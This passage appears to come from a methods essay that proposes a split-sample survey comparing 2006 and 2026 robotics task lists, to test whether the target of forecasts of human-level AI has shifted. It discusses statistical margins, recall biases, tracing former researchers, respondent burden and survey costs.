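The baseline has moved by 24 percentage points, which adds 75 years to the forecast. The whole difference comes from replacing old tasks with harder ones, since both groups gave the shared tasks the same rating. If the group with the 2026 list had rated the shared tasks lower, that would suggest seeing today's ambitions makes people stricter. A higher total on the 2026 list would mean the field had drifted towards tasks that suit its robots.

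If individual averages have a standard deviation of 20 points, the 95% margin on the difference is fairly large, about 8 points either way. Most of this uncertainty comes from the leavers, because 20 people in each half represent 600. Adding more leavers to the sample would narrow the margin much more than adding the same number of people who stayed.

The test could still understate how far the goal has moved. A respondent who reads "fetch a drink" in the 2006 list may picture a crowded modern kitchen, when the original authors had a tidy laboratory in mind. Describing the setting as well as the task would help. The test also measures only changes in the goal, so if both halves misremember the robots of 2006 in the same way, comparing their answers won't reveal the error. The seed questions and the second group are meant to detect it.

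AI Impacts found in a split sample that asking about occupations instead of HLMI lowered the chance respondents gave for twenty years ahead from 10% to 0.01%. But neither Hanson nor AI Impacts compared a field's old definition with its current one. A larger survey could add a third group that receives AI Impacts' usual wording with no list of tasks. If this group answered 18%, they would seem to have in mind something close to the 2026 list, and analysts would have a reason to reinterpret the earlier surveys.

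### Time, money and people

The first obstacle is that old documents leave out details the survey needs. Researchers in 2006 wrote to win grants and get papers accepted, and few had any reason to specify details such as how reliably a robot should fold a shirt. The surveyors will have to supply some of the missing detail themselves, and what they know in 2026 could bias their choices. They should publish the original sentences next to their own versions so that others can dispute the changes.

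Many of the people who left will be hard to find. Their old university addresses may no longer work, some will have changed their names, and some will have died. Those who have done well in a related business are probably the easiest to trace, which could introduce a new bias. Leavers may also know little about today's robots, so they would need to see some of the second group's evidence before answering.

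Length is also a problem. Six tasks, each with two ratings and two vignettes, already require 24 answers before anyone reaches the questions about inputs, dates or mugs. Hu, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Anchoring Vignette Methodology in Health Surveys with Image Vignettes*, warn that vignettes take time and burden respondents, and they tried using pictures instead of text. Short videos of robots might work even better here. Long exercises also lose people. Hemming and colleagues invited 305 people, of whom 76 answered the first round and 58 stayed for the second.

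At the rate LEAP pays its experts, 200 answers would cost about $33,000, not counting staff or the second group. According to Jiang and colleagues' guide, an IDEA exercise takes two weeks to four months to prepare and two to six weeks to run. Searching the documents from 2006 would take additional time.

If the budget is too small for all this, the seed questions and expected dates are the easiest parts to drop. The split-sample test is worth keeping because each respondent still fills in only one questionnaire, so almost the only added cost is compiling a second list of tasks.
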